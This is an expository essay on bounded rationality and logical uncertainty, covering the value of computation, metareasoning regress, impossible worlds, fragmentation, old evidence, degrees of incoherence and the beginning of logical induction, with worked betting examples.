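An agent that knows every program's output is close to logically omniscient. It knows whether 8,051 is prime and whether two railway maps match, because some program can determine each answer. It still has to run a program because, in this model, it can act only through a program it chose in advance, and that program has to work through its input step by step.

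The theorem seems to isolate a pure speed-up, though Halpern and Pass do not relate it to the difference between saving time and changing conclusions. It still assumes that the agent is omniscient about outputs, but not that deliberation has no cost. Since the agent already knows what follows from what, the prover can only save it running time. Without these conditions the bound fails. An agent that doubts whether the two maps match, and has a large bet on the question, might pay a great deal for twenty rounds with the prover and very little for a computer twice as fast.

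### How a speed-up can reverse a verdict

Even a pure speed-up can change what an agent concludes by a deadline. Suppose a file contains five reports on whether a hidden digit is 1 or 0. Each report is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and the agent starts with even odds. The reports read 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Each report of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of 1 by 0.7/0.3, and each report of 0 divides them by the same factor.

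An agent with time for two reports ends with a credence in 1 of

0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84,

so it guesses 1. An agent with time for all five has two reports for 1 and three for 0. Two of each cancel out, leaving a credence in 1 of 0.30, so this agent guesses 0. Both agents have the same file and the same prior, and both reason correctly about what they have read. They differ only in speed.

The faster computer changes the conclusion on the deadline reading but only saves time on the limit reading, since the slower agent would also have reached 0.30 eventually. The speed-up is worth having on either reading because, before anyone opens the file, an agent that will read two reports has a 70% chance of guessing right, and one that will read five has about an 84% chance.

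A cost on computation can have the same effect as a deadline. Halpern and Pass use a model with such a cost to explain why people give too much weight to early evidence. Their agent gains 1 for guessing a digit correctly and loses c for each report it reads. Once it has read enough, it is likely to gain less than c from reading another report, so it ignores the rest.

Suppose a right guess about our file is worth $1 and each report costs 4 cents to read. After reading two 1s, the agent would change its guess only if all three remaining reports were 0, and it puts the probability of that at about 7.6%. Reading on would gain 3 cents on average and cost 6, so the agent stops and guesses 1. If each report costs 1 cent, reading on costs about 1.5 cents on average, so the agent continues, finds three 0s and guesses 0. Averaged over all the files it might receive, the agent's net gain is about 70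 cents at the higher price and 80 cents at the lower one, so the fourfold speed-up is worth about 10 cents.

This is a problem for the limit reading. The agent that pays 4 cents stops by choice, and it would still guess 1 if it had a hundred years, because it has decided that the other reports aren't worth reading. "Unlimited further thought" might mean the thinking the agent would choose to do at the current price, or the thinking it would do if thinking were free. The cheaper computer changes the conclusion only in the first sense.

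Halpern and Pass explain belief polarization in the same way. Suppose two people read the file, and each stops once she is 85% sure of either answer. One starts with a credence of 0.6 that the answer is 1, and the other starts with 0.4. After two reports, the first has reached 0.89 and stops. The second is at 0.78, so she keeps reading, and after all five reports she is at 0.22. They had access to the same evidence but end up much further apart than they started.

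Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe such behaviour as the outcome of "quite rational decisions". Halpern and Pass had also applied the idea to a study of Harvard professors, in which older staff who already had a health plan switched to new options much less often than new staff chose them. Someone with a tolerable plan may reasonably decide that comparing the alternatives is too much work. These models show that the effort of thinking is enough to produce the biases, but not that it is what produces them in people, who might cling to first impressions even if reading took no effort.

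### The value of one more computation

To decide whether to read a third report, the agent had to estimate what reading it was worth. Deciding what to think about, and for how long, is called metareasoning. Its central quantity is the value of computation. For an agent that will act straight after computation c, this is

VOC(c) = the average over results r of [the highest EU(A) given r] − [the highest EU(A) now] − the cost of c.

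The net value of a computation is the ordinary value of information, with the computation's result in place of an observation, minus the cost of computing. For a logically omniscient agent, this is always minus the cost, but for any other agent it can be positive.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to James Matheson and I. J. Good, who both published it in 1968. Good wanted to use it to control the search in computer chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later made the problem sequential, so that a computation may be worth running because of the further computations it makes worthwhile. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, their value of computation assumes that the agent continues optimally after computation c, and it subtracts the cost of the whole sequence of computations. The agent stops thinking when no computation has a positive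 value.

In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a paper from 1987, Horvitz (2013) applies this kind of accounting to intensive care. A computer is estimating the probability that a patient has a certain condition. Its estimate becomes more precise with time, but the patient is gasping for breath, so an estimate of any given precision is worth less the later it arrives. The net value of the estimate rises to a peak and then falls, and the computer should stop at the peak.

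Horvitz then compares two methods. One improves its estimate quickly at first and slowly later, while the other starts slowly but does better in the long run. While the patient is fairly stable, the slow starter gives the better result, even after accounting for the delay. If the patient suddenly gets worse, delay does more harm and the quick starter becomes the better choice. The example uses sketched curves instead of data, but it shows that the best way to think can depend on the deadline even when the question stays the same.

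Hay and colleagues treat the problem mathematically. If each computation costs c and the agent performs N of them before it acts, where N may depend on the results, its expected net utility is

the expected value of [the highest EU(A) after N computations − c × N].

They prove that, under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. Learning the hidden digit for certain would be worth 50 cents to our agent, so at 4 cents per report it should expect to read at most 12.5 reports, however many the file contains.

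This limit applies to the average, and a particular case can exceed it. With an endless supply of reports at 4 cents each, the best policy is to read until one answer leads by two. From a tie, the next two reports produce another tie with probability 0.42, and this can happen many times in a row. In about 3 cases in 100,000, the agent spends more than the dollar it is trying to win. This is not a mistake, because at each point the money already spent is gone and the next report is worth its price.

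Finding the best policy is often hard, so many systems use a myopic rule, which runs a computation only if it would be worthwhile as the last one before acting. Hay and colleagues note that this rule tends to stop too early, since it often takes several computations to change an agent's mind. Our file is an extreme case. After one report of 1, the agent's credence is 0.7. A second report would raise it to 0.84 or lower it to 0.5, and the agent would not do better by switching to 0 in either case. The second report alone is therefore worth nothing, so a myopic agent stops after the first, however low the cost of another.

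Suppose a faster computer cuts the price of a report from 4 cents to 1 cent. The myopic agent saves 3 cents and still guesses 1, while an agent with the best policy gains 10 cents and changes its guess to 0. The same speed-up changes only the second agent's conclusion because the two agents estimate the value of further thought differently.

### The regress of deciding how to decide

Estimating the value of thinking itself takes thinking. An agent that accounts for the cost of computation should apparently account for the cost of this estimate too, then for the cost of deciding how carefully to make it, and so on. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) expresses this regress in symbols. If a policy has utility U and evaluating it has cost C, the agent must search for the policy with the highest U − C, and that search has its own cost C′. The paper concludes that metareasoning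 ultimately fails as a model of bounded rationality.

The higher levels can also require a lot of computation. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* gives hardness results for three common tasks, including dividing thinking time among several problems. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues studied agents that must choose at every step between planning and acting, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. They prove that finding the best mixture of the two is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself. But it still takes appreciably more computation than planning, and setting up the problem may require the agent to run its planner to the end, which is the work it was trying to avoid.

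Halpern and Pass mostly set the regress aside. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), the version of their theory for games, they don't count the computation players use to find the best program. They consider this appropriate for players who have enough experience to know how the programs behave. In the paper on single agents, they acknowledge that it takes computation to work out the probability that a program will halt in time or give a correct answer. The values they assign to speed-ups and conversations therefore apply to an agent that can choose its program without any computation.

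One reply is to do the optimization outside the agent. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would have higher expected utility in the same environment. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* develops this standard, and *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) explains that the standard applies to the whole program rather than to each act or computation. A bounded-optimal program therefore need not reason about its own reasoning, and may instead contain a good rule for when to stop.

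Somebody still has to find the program, but only once. At 1 cent per report, the best policy for our file earns about 11 cents more than the myopic rule. If working out that policy costs $10, the cost is recovered after 93 files, so it is not worth it for somebody with a single file. This reply is therefore strong for recurring decisions but weak for unique ones, such as whether to emigrate.

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) imagines a choice between $100 and a prize that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent knows these payoffs but not whether the number is prime, so we should add ways of computing the answer to its options. It may not know whether its calculator can handle the number, so we should also add ways of finding that out, such as buying a book of algorithms. Each addition creates new uncertainties and so new options,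 which leads to a regress. Lipman proves that if we continue long enough, possibly beyond every finite stage, we reach a set of options that already includes every way of refining the agent's view of that set. We can then consistently assume that the agent takes the option it perceives as best.

In this account the theorist, not the agent, goes through the infinite sequence. That answers the charge of inconsistency but doesn't help the agent choose. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, doubts that such limits have much to do with the problems bounded agents face, because each level takes much more effort to solve than the one below and the benefits soon shrink.

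Thorstad also objects to the common view that an act is rational whenever it results from rational deliberation. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, although the tempting answer is 10. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so a sensible policy will sometimes let a wrong one through. The decision not to check can then be rational even though the answer is wrong, and Thorstad wants to judge the two separately. Similarly, the agent that stopped after two reports was right to stop, given the computation needed to continue, even though the file as a whole supports the other answer.

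A more modest reply is to accept that the highest level of reasoning will be suboptimal, as *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) does. Horvitz thought that designers would have to use experience or rules of thumb to limit effort at the metalevel. The agent then needs only an estimate whose benefit outweighs the computation it takes. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) similarly argues that some metareasoning can be better than either none or an attempt at perfection.

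Experiments suggest that an agent can benefit from estimating the value of further thought, even imperfectly. Hay and colleagues modified a strong program for the board game Go, which chooses its moves by simulating many games. Their version used a quick-to-compute upper bound on the value of further simulations to decide which first moves to explore and when to stop, and it saved unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the original. Lin and colleagues assume that the current step of planning will be the last, and predict its benefit from how quickly the planner's cost estimates have been falling. In their simulations this worked well where there was much to gain from metareasoning. An agent using such estimates may still stop at the wrong point in a particular case, as the myopic reader of our file shows.

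Recent work often leaves the question of how an agent finds its policy unanswered. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) observes that the field usually describes the best policy and neglects how anyone arrives at it, whether through evolution and development or through the agent's own efforts. Training is one possible way. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues for teaching language models when to reason at length. A model receives a question x, writes out a chain of reasoning z and gives an answer. If y is the correct answer, the training reward for the chain is

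log P(y given x and z) − log P(y given x) − γ × the number of tokens in z,

where tokens are the short pieces of text that the model writes and γ is the price of one token. The first two terms measure how much the chain helps, much as usable information does for a single case. Suppose the chain has 300 tokens and γ is 0.001, so that it costs 0.3. If it raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, it gains 1.39 (in natural logarithms) and is well worth writing. If it raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.95, it gains only 0.05 and the reward is negative. According to Oh and Gobet, models trained in this way write shorter chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems.

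The trainer can compute this reward because they know the right answer. In use, nobody needs to calculate the value of thinking, since the model has learned to think for about the right length of time. This stops the regress in the same way as bounded optimality does, by working out the policy in advance. But what the model has learned depends on the training questions and on the token penalty γ. If faster hardware later makes tokens quicker to generate, the model will presumably stop thinking too soon and need retraining to make full use of the speed-up.

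## How a proof can count as something learned

A calculator is useful only to an agent that thinks more than one result is possible. Halpern and Pass allowed for this by letting their agent be uncertain about arithmetic. They said little about what these possibilities are, when logic rules out all but one, or about how a proof affects them. Philosophers have proposed several answers.

### Possibilities nobody has ruled out yet

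Hacking's 1967 paper, which took up Savage's digit of π, gives the simplest answer, that something is possible for a person until she rules it out, even if it is inconsistent. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) builds a version of Bayesianism on this idea, with rules for a logically ignorant person's credences, for how she should change them when she learns a logical fact, and for when her ignorance is irrational.

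Ann has divided 8,051 by the first six primes without finding a factor. She might give a credence of 0.6 to the number being prime, 0.01 to its being divisible by 83, and 0.39 to its being composite but not divisible by 83. Only one of these is arithmetically possible, but she doesn't know which, and her credences sum to 1 over the possibilities she recognizes. When a calculator shows that 8,051 is 83 × 97, she conditions in the ordinary way by dropping the two possibilities that don't fit, and her credence that 8,051 is prime falls from 0.6 to 0.

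Without the calculator she bets and expects 6, as before. With it she expects to win 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise to decline the bet and get 5, an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. The calculator is now worth 2 to her, and the theorem about free information applies to it as it would to a weather report.

Because the agent decides what counts as possible, Seidenfeld and colleagues ask what remains of the old distinction between coherent and incoherent credences. The woman in the earlier example had credence 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation, and paid $105 for two tickets that were bound to pay $100 between them. She could protest that she hasn't ruled out both being true. If she puts 0.70 on the statement alone, 0.25 on the negation alone and 0.05 on both together, her credences sum to 1. In the third possibility both tickets pay, so she expects to collect 0.95 × $100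 + 0.05 × $200 = $105. The price is fair according to her credences, yet she will certainly lose $5.

There has to be some limit on what a rational person may leave open, but Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show why it is hard to draw one. It seems reasonable to let people miss difficult entailments but not obvious ones. For example, nobody who understands "and" should be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. In general, if A obviously entails B, a person's credence in A should be no higher than her credence in B. But many long proofs are chains of obvious steps. If her credence never drops from one line to the next, it can't be lower at the end than at the start. So a person who respects every obvious step also respects the difficult entailment from the first line to the last, even though she was supposed to be allowed to miss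 it.

### Mercury and old evidence

Another construction came out of a puzzle about scientific evidence. Bayesians usually hold that evidence supports a theory if conditioning on the evidence would raise the theory's credence. Conditioning on something that already has credence 1 changes nothing, so, as Eells explains, it seems that known evidence cannot support a newly invented theory. Yet Clark Glymour had described historical cases in which it apparently did. The standard example is Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit's closest point to the Sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory implies. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity gives the right shift, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory.

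The change in 1915 was that somebody did the calculation. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber proposed treating "h implies e" as a separate statement with its own credence. To make it behave like an implication, he required the credence that h and "h implies e" are both true to equal the credence that h, "h implies e" and e are all true. So an agent that knows e is false can't give any credence to h being true and implying e.

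With the same numbers as in the eclipse example, a physicist starts with credence 0.2 that general relativity is true and implies the known shift, 0.3 that it is false but implies the known shift, and 0.5 that it is false and implies a different shift. (For simplicity, he is sure that the theory implies some shift.) The constraint excludes the fourth combination, since a true theory can't imply a wrong shift. When the calculation gives the known shift, he rules out the third possibility, and his credence in the theory doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. By calculation alone, he makes the same update that the astronomer of 1919 made after observing the sky.

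His calculation can also be worth money. Suppose a ticket costs $3 and pays $10 if the theory is true. At a credence of 0.2, he wouldn't buy it. The calculation has an even chance of raising his credence to 0.4, which would make the ticket worth $4 and give him an expected gain of $1. Otherwise his credence drops to 0 and he declines. The calculation is therefore worth 50 cents.

As Seidenfeld and colleagues describe the proposal, Garber relaxes omniscience only for logic beyond the sentential operators, such as "and", "or" and "not". The agent must still know whatever follows from those operators alone, which is exactly what a SAT solver works out. The agent must give credence 0 to any formula that no assignment satisfies, even one with a million clauses, so a solver won't improve its bets on such formulas. But the derivations in Christiano's relativity textbook could teach it something.

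It is doubtful that the construction solves the puzzle it was built for. A student who learns general relativity and the Mercury calculation from the same page never believes one without the other, yet Mercury surely supports the theory for her too. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach of this kind can solve the problem, and that classical Bayesianism has a straightforward solution. Later authors extended the approach to theories that explain the evidence without strictly implying it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these extensions are either unsound or under-motivated. If the critics are right, old evidence is no reason to give up the assumption of logical omniscience, though there are other reasons to do so. The study of calculators needs only the fact that the physicist's credence changed when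 he finished the calculation.

### Impossible worlds

An impossible world is a possibility in which something logically false holds, such as 8,051 being prime. Most of Ann's possibilities are impossible worlds. In one simple version, a world is a list that marks each sentence true or false, and the marks need not be consistent. The agent spreads its credence over these lists, and a proof removes the lists that conflict with it. Calculations then have value in the same way as observations, provided they might change what the agent does.

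Elga and Rayo point out two questions that anyone who builds a decision theory on such lists has to answer. The first is how to evaluate an act that can be described in more than one way. Suppose a pianist can press a key with the ring finger of her left hand, which is both the second finger from the left and the fourth from the right. If her lists needn't fit together, the expected utility of using the second finger from the left may differ from that of using the fourth from the right, although they are the same act. The second question is how to update on evidence that can be described in more than one way. Someone who walks outside can learn that it is sunny and windy or that it is windy and sunny, and may end up with different credences. By the same reasoning, what a calculator is worth to Ann could depend on whether it prints 83 × 97 or 97 × 83. Elga and Rayo don't claim that either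 question is unanswerable.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a more basic complaint in *Logical omniscience*, a 2026 post on his blog. He imagines making a chess move without noticing that it lets his opponent mate him in two. He asks whether he then gave some credence to an impossible situation in which the move was safe, and what that situation would be like. A situation in which the opponent's bishop can't move won't do, because he knew that it could. Every other candidate fails in the same way, because he knew each of the facts that make up the threat but had trouble accessing what he knew.

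One could answer that an impossible world can be a list on which "the move is safe" is marked true alongside all the facts about the bishop, whether or not anyone can picture such a situation. This is consistent with the formalism, but the list only records that he made the mistake. It doesn't help predict which mistakes he will make or how much a hint would help.

### Learning what a sentence means

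Robert Stalnaker's approach keeps ordinary possible worlds and changes the account of what is learned. A theorem is true in every possible world, so on this account nobody can learn it. But a person can be ignorant of the fact that a particular sentence expresses a truth, because that is a contingent fact about language. Schwarz illustrates this with a man in a T-shirt who knows it's warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but says he doesn't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, which is the same temperature. He doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works. Likewise, somebody who doesn't know whether a dodecahedron has 12 faces may not know what the word means.

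On this view, the possibilities are worlds in which words and symbols mean different things, and all of them are consistent. The agent updates by ordinary conditioning and obeys the probability axioms throughout. A calculator, like a dictionary, gives the agent information about what symbols mean, so it is worth consulting for the same reason as any other source of facts. However, if Ann bets on the fact that 8,051 is prime, she loses in every possible world, so the bet is worth nothing to her from the start. Her bet has to pay according to whether the sentence "8,051 is prime" is true, which an ordinary bettor would hardly think of as a different bet.

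Schwarz accepts this for the easy cases and not for the hard ones. He recently explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b is

10a + b = 9a + (a + b),

and 9a is always divisible by 3, so the number leaves the same remainder as a + b. She had no gap in her vocabulary, and at no point could she have said "oh, I didn't know that". She had all the pieces and hadn't put them together.

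### Watson and the note

Elga and Rayo try to model this failure to put things together. In their main example, Professor Moriarty has given Dr Watson a logic problem that takes experts hours to solve. A bomb will go off unless Watson answers correctly by noon, which is seconds away. Watson then hears that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. If eight answers look equally good to him, guessing gives him a one in eight chance of being right, while looking at the note makes him safe. But standard theory assumes that Watson is logically omniscient, so he would already know the answer. It therefore implies that he should leave the note alone, because looking takes a small effort and would gain him nothing.

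Elga and Rayo's remedy is to give a person several sets of credences, each for use in a different situation. Take a crossword entry with four blanks followed by MT. A solver may be stuck on it even though she can spell "dreamt" and would immediately say yes if asked whether it is an English word ending in MT. She can use what she knows to answer that question but not to fill in the entry. Elga and Rayo represent her by a table whose rows each pair a type of situation with a coherent set of credences. She ought to choose the act with the highest expected utility according to the row for the situation she is in.

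They borrow Stalnaker's idea about language to fill in the rows. There are possible worlds where "&" doesn't mean "and", so a coherent set of credences can leave open how the symbol works in a given sentence. In each situation, rational people need only know how the logical words apply to the sentences they are attending to. This avoids the argument about chains of obvious steps, because each step can be available in some row without any row containing them all. Gottlob Frege understood his own system of logic as well as anyone, but he needed Bertrand Russell's letter of 1902 to see that the axioms he had written were inconsistent.

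To show how thinking works, Elga and Rayo have Moriarty's associate offer Watson a bet. It costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S stands for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy":

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

The sentence is a contradiction. Its first part is true exactly when S is, its last part is true exactly when W is, and its middle part rules out both at once. In one of their models, Watson treats sentences he hasn't analysed rather like coin tosses. If he attends only to the whole sentence and one of its parts, his credence in the whole sentence is at least 1/4. If it is exactly 1/4, a snap decision to buy has an expected gain of 0.25 × £100 − £5 = £20, but he would lose his £5 because the sentence can't be true.

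Instead he decides to think. He attends to "S" and "not W", and learns how "and" joins them. Then he attends to the left half of the sentence, and so on. Each step makes a little more logical information obvious, and every row of his table conditions on it. By the end his credence in the sentence is 0 and he declines. If he expected at the outset that thinking would settle the matter, he expected to buy a winning ticket a quarter of the time and to decline otherwise, for an average gain of £23.75. So thinking was worth £3.75 to him, less the effort. The same calculation governs what he thinks about next. A fresh part of the sentence is likely to teach him something, whereas a sweet childhood memory is not. (Elga and Rayo acknowledge that deciding what to think about invites the familiar regress.)

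I think the model's main weakness is not that it is too lax but that it is both too strict and too lax.

Elga and Rayo's model is too strict about single steps. Sinan Dogramaci pointed out to them that it requires a poker player who attends to "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart" to have at once a credence of exactly 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52 that the card is one or the other, though many reasonable players would need a moment to work this out. The model is also too lenient about combining steps, because Watson's rows incorporate everything he has noticed and never lose any of it. Schwarz observes that people can typically put two or three facts together and act on the result, but fail with seven or eight, and that the fragmentation models he knows don't account for this. He suspects there may be no simple description of what people can retrieve. Elga and Rayo also expect that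 the details for ordinary humans are too messy for concise mathematics.

### The Statistician's Stooge

Seidenfeld and colleagues discuss a way for an agent to stay coherent and still learn about π by arranging not to hear certain facts. The method uses I. J. Good's fictional Statistician's Stooge, an assistant who sees all the data and passes on only what the statistician has asked for.

Their statistician knows that π begins 3.14159 but can't work out the next digit, which is 2. She also knows from school geometry that a square with its corners on a circle of radius r has area 2r². A random point in the circle therefore lands in the square with probability 2r²/πr² = 2/π, or about 0.6366. That is her credence, but she doesn't know exactly what it is because she can't calculate it past the fourth decimal place. She therefore can't tell whether a bet at a price of 0.63662 per unit is favourable.

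The Stooge draws random points in the circle and tells her how many landed in a region S, but not that S is the square. As far as she knows, S could be any region constructible with ruler and compass, so she can coherently be uncertain about its share of the circle. In the example, he draws 10^16 points, and the proportion in S is 0.63661977236. Starting from a uniform prior, she ends up more than 99.9% confident that the share is between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The Stooge knows that the share is 2/π and uses this to convert her result into a credence of at least 0.999 that the missing digit is 2.

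This works only if he doesn't tell her about the square. If he did, coherence would require her to be certain that the share is exactly 2/π, and she would learn nothing from the 10^16 points. She would again have a credence she couldn't calculate. What he withholds is true, relevant and free. The principle of total evidence requires people to use everything they know, and the theorem about free information implies that an ideal agent never expects to lose by looking at it. Yet the statistician does better by not being told. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because it assumes that an agent who learns something can work out what to believe afterwards, and she can't.

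Seidenfeld and colleagues object that it isn't clear how she should instruct the Stooge. She would have to specify exactly which mathematical facts she overlooks so that he could replace them with a suitable unknown quantity. The method also looks absurdly slow as a way of finding a digit, since the draws would take more than 300 years at a million points a second.

### Measuring incoherence

Their own proposal is to keep the axioms and accept that uncertainty about mathematics violates them. Some violations are worse than others, just as rounding credences to two decimal places is worse than rounding them to ten. They measure how bad a violation is by dividing the loss a clever opponent can guarantee by the amount at stake. The woman with the two tickets put up $105 and was sure to lose $5, so her rate of loss was about 4.8%. Someone with credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 in three possibilities,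 exactly one of which is true, has a rate of one third.

For single mathematical statements, they divide by the size of the bet instead. The degree of incoherence is then the distance between the credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Since 8,051 is not prime, Ann's credence of 0.6 that it is prime has a degree of incoherence of 0.6, which a calculator reduces to 0. On this account, the benefit of a correct calculation is a reduction in incoherence, which is a different quantity from a gain in expected utility.

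Seidenfeld and colleagues show that Bayes' rule is still a good way for an incoherent agent to learn. Suppose a bookmaker has credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in three possibilities, which sum to only 0.9. He has to price a bet on the third against the first, with all money returned if the second turns out true. The Bayesian price is 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67, and by quoting it he avoids increasing his rate of loss. Seidenfeld and colleagues also prove that if an agent's prior rules nothing out and its credences about the data, given each hypothesis, are coherent, then conditioning on enough data will almost surely lead it to the truth and reduce its incoherence to zero. The statistician can therefore do without the Stooge. She can know that S is the square, start with an incoherent prior over the value of 2/π, and still learn from the random points.

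The long run can take a long time to arrive, however, and incoherence can rise in the meantime. About 11% of numbers near 8,000 are prime, so Ann might have started with a credence of 0.11 that 8,051 was prime. After six correct divisions, her credence was 0.6. Her degree of incoherence had risen more than fivefold, even though every step was sound. She had no way of noticing, because she would have needed to know whether 8,051 was prime to calculate her distance from the truth.

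### Omniscience as an ideal

Some philosophers would deny that any of this counts against logical omniscience. Elga and Rayo cite David Christensen, who had described a structurally similar case about betting one's house, and Declan Smithies, who distinguishes ideal standards of rationality from ordinary ones. Ideal standards require a person to be certain of every logical truth, but Watson is perfectly reasonable by ordinary standards, which don't require that much. An ideal needn't be attainable, just as no human plays perfect chess, but we can still call a move a mistake because perfect play would have avoided it.

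This is a good defence of omniscience as a standard for judging beliefs, but it is much less help to Watson. He can't follow the instruction to be certain of the right answer, because he doesn't know which answer is right. The only way he can imitate the ideal agent is to leave the note alone, and then he would probably be blown up. Copying one feature of an ideal without the others can be worse than ignoring the ideal. Elga and Rayo hope that even a defender of omniscience will agree that looking at the note is in some sense the smart thing to do. They compare the case to an irrational prior, where someone who considers a person's starting credences irrational may still want a theory of what she should do, given that she has them.

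### The credence before the proof

All these constructions explain how Ann can move from 0.6 to 0 when the calculator displays the factors, but they do little to explain why she should have started at 0.6. She could have conditioned just as correctly from a credence of 0.99 or 0.01, but the calculator would then have been worth only 0.05 to her, compared with 2 at a credence of 0.6 and 2.5 at 0.5. The value of a computational aid therefore depends on the agent's starting credence, which these theories mostly leave up to the agent.

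Kurt Gödel considered the claim that, for every n, there is a digit other than 0 between the nth and the n²th digits of π. He thought the claim's probability approaches 1 as one checks it for larger and larger n. George Boolos wondered whether it makes sense to ask for which n the probability passes 0.999. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, takes up Boolos's doubt and asks whether credences in unproved statements can be right or wrong at all. For a single statement the answer is trivial, because the best credence is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. MacFie therefore assesses methods of assigning credences over a whole class of problems, subject to a limit on computation.

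A method can be scored by the average squared distance between its credences and the truth, with lower scores being better. Among numbers like Ann's that survive the six divisions, about 60% are prime. A method that can't tell them apart scores 0.24 if it always answers 0.6, and 0.33 if it always answers 0.9, so 0.6 is the right credence for that class. But 8,051 also belongs to a class for which the right credence is 0. It equals 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and every number that is a difference of two squares whose roots are more than 1 apart is composite. MacFie counts the choice of class as a remaining source of subjectivity. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, avoids this choice by putting a condition on the agent's whole sequence of credences as theorems arrive.

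## Logical induction, where credences move as theorems arrive

When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, many mathematicians were inclined to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) mention this inclination in *Logical Induction* and ask how large the increase should be. Conditioning alone can't answer this, because the increase depends on the agent's starting credences. They use an imaginary stock market to answer it.

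### Sentences as shares

Logical induction treats each sentence of a formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, as a stock. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the agent posts a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence and has to buy or sell shares at that price. The price is the agent's credence in the sentence, so a price of 60 cents is a credence of 0.6.

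The agent has to write its credences down, which separates what it believes from what it could work out. Most people know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count if the sum has a few dozen ones. Coherence requires the same credence for the long sum as for the short one, but the market lets an agent post a price of 50 cents until it has counted.

Theorems reach the market through a deductive process, a list of sentences that grows day by day, like a database to which mathematicians add machine-checked proofs. In the standard example, the list on day n, D_n, contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

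Many sentences will never be proved or disproved, so shares in them need to be valued some other way. A world marks every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if it marks every sentence in D_n true. A world in which 8,051 is prime can therefore be plausible until D_n rules it out, much as Hacking let a person treat something as possible until she had excluded it. Plausible worlds must respect the sentential operators, as Garber's agent had to, but the posted prices needn't do so on any given day.

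### Trading against the agent

A trader is a program that places buy and sell orders each day after seeing every price up to and including that day's. It must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

Suppose the agent posts 90 cents for 1 + 1 = 2, 5 cents for 1 + 1 ≠ 2, and 98 cents for Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A trader buys four shares of the first, sells three of the second and sells one of the third. It pays

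4 × $0.90 − 3 × $0.05 − 1 × $0.98 = $2.47.

Once the list settles that 1 + 1 = 2, the four shares are worth $4 in every plausible world, and the trader owes nothing on the three it sold. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the trader owes $1 on the last share, so its holdings are worth $3 and it has gained 53 cents. If the conjecture is false, it has gained $1.53. The trader profits either way, although it may lose 2 cents on Goldbach.

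One such profit doesn't count against the agent. But suppose the agent keeps charging 50 cents for 1 + 1 = 2 forever, and the theorem joins the list on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $4.50 by day 9, and in some plausible worlds its shares are worthless. From day 10 each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so by day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead. Its possible losses never exceed $4.50, but its profit grows without limit. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

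The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A sequence of credences that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

The criterion weakens the betting argument for coherence. In that argument, one sure profit for a bookmaker is enough to show that the agent is irrational, and, as Eells pointed out, a bookmaker can get one just by knowing a logical fact that the agent doesn't. Ann's bet on 8,051 doesn't violate the new criterion. She would violate it only if she kept offering bets from which some reasonably fast program could profit without limit. The traders' limit doesn't have to be polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit would give a "dumber" inductor that runs faster.

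### Finding the prices

It isn't obvious that any program can meet the criterion, because the traders see the day's prices before they order, and the agent has to anticipate their orders when it sets those prices. For example, the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" is true if its price is below 50 cents, which makes a share worth $1, and false otherwise, which makes a share worth nothing. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or more therefore profits at any price the agent sets.

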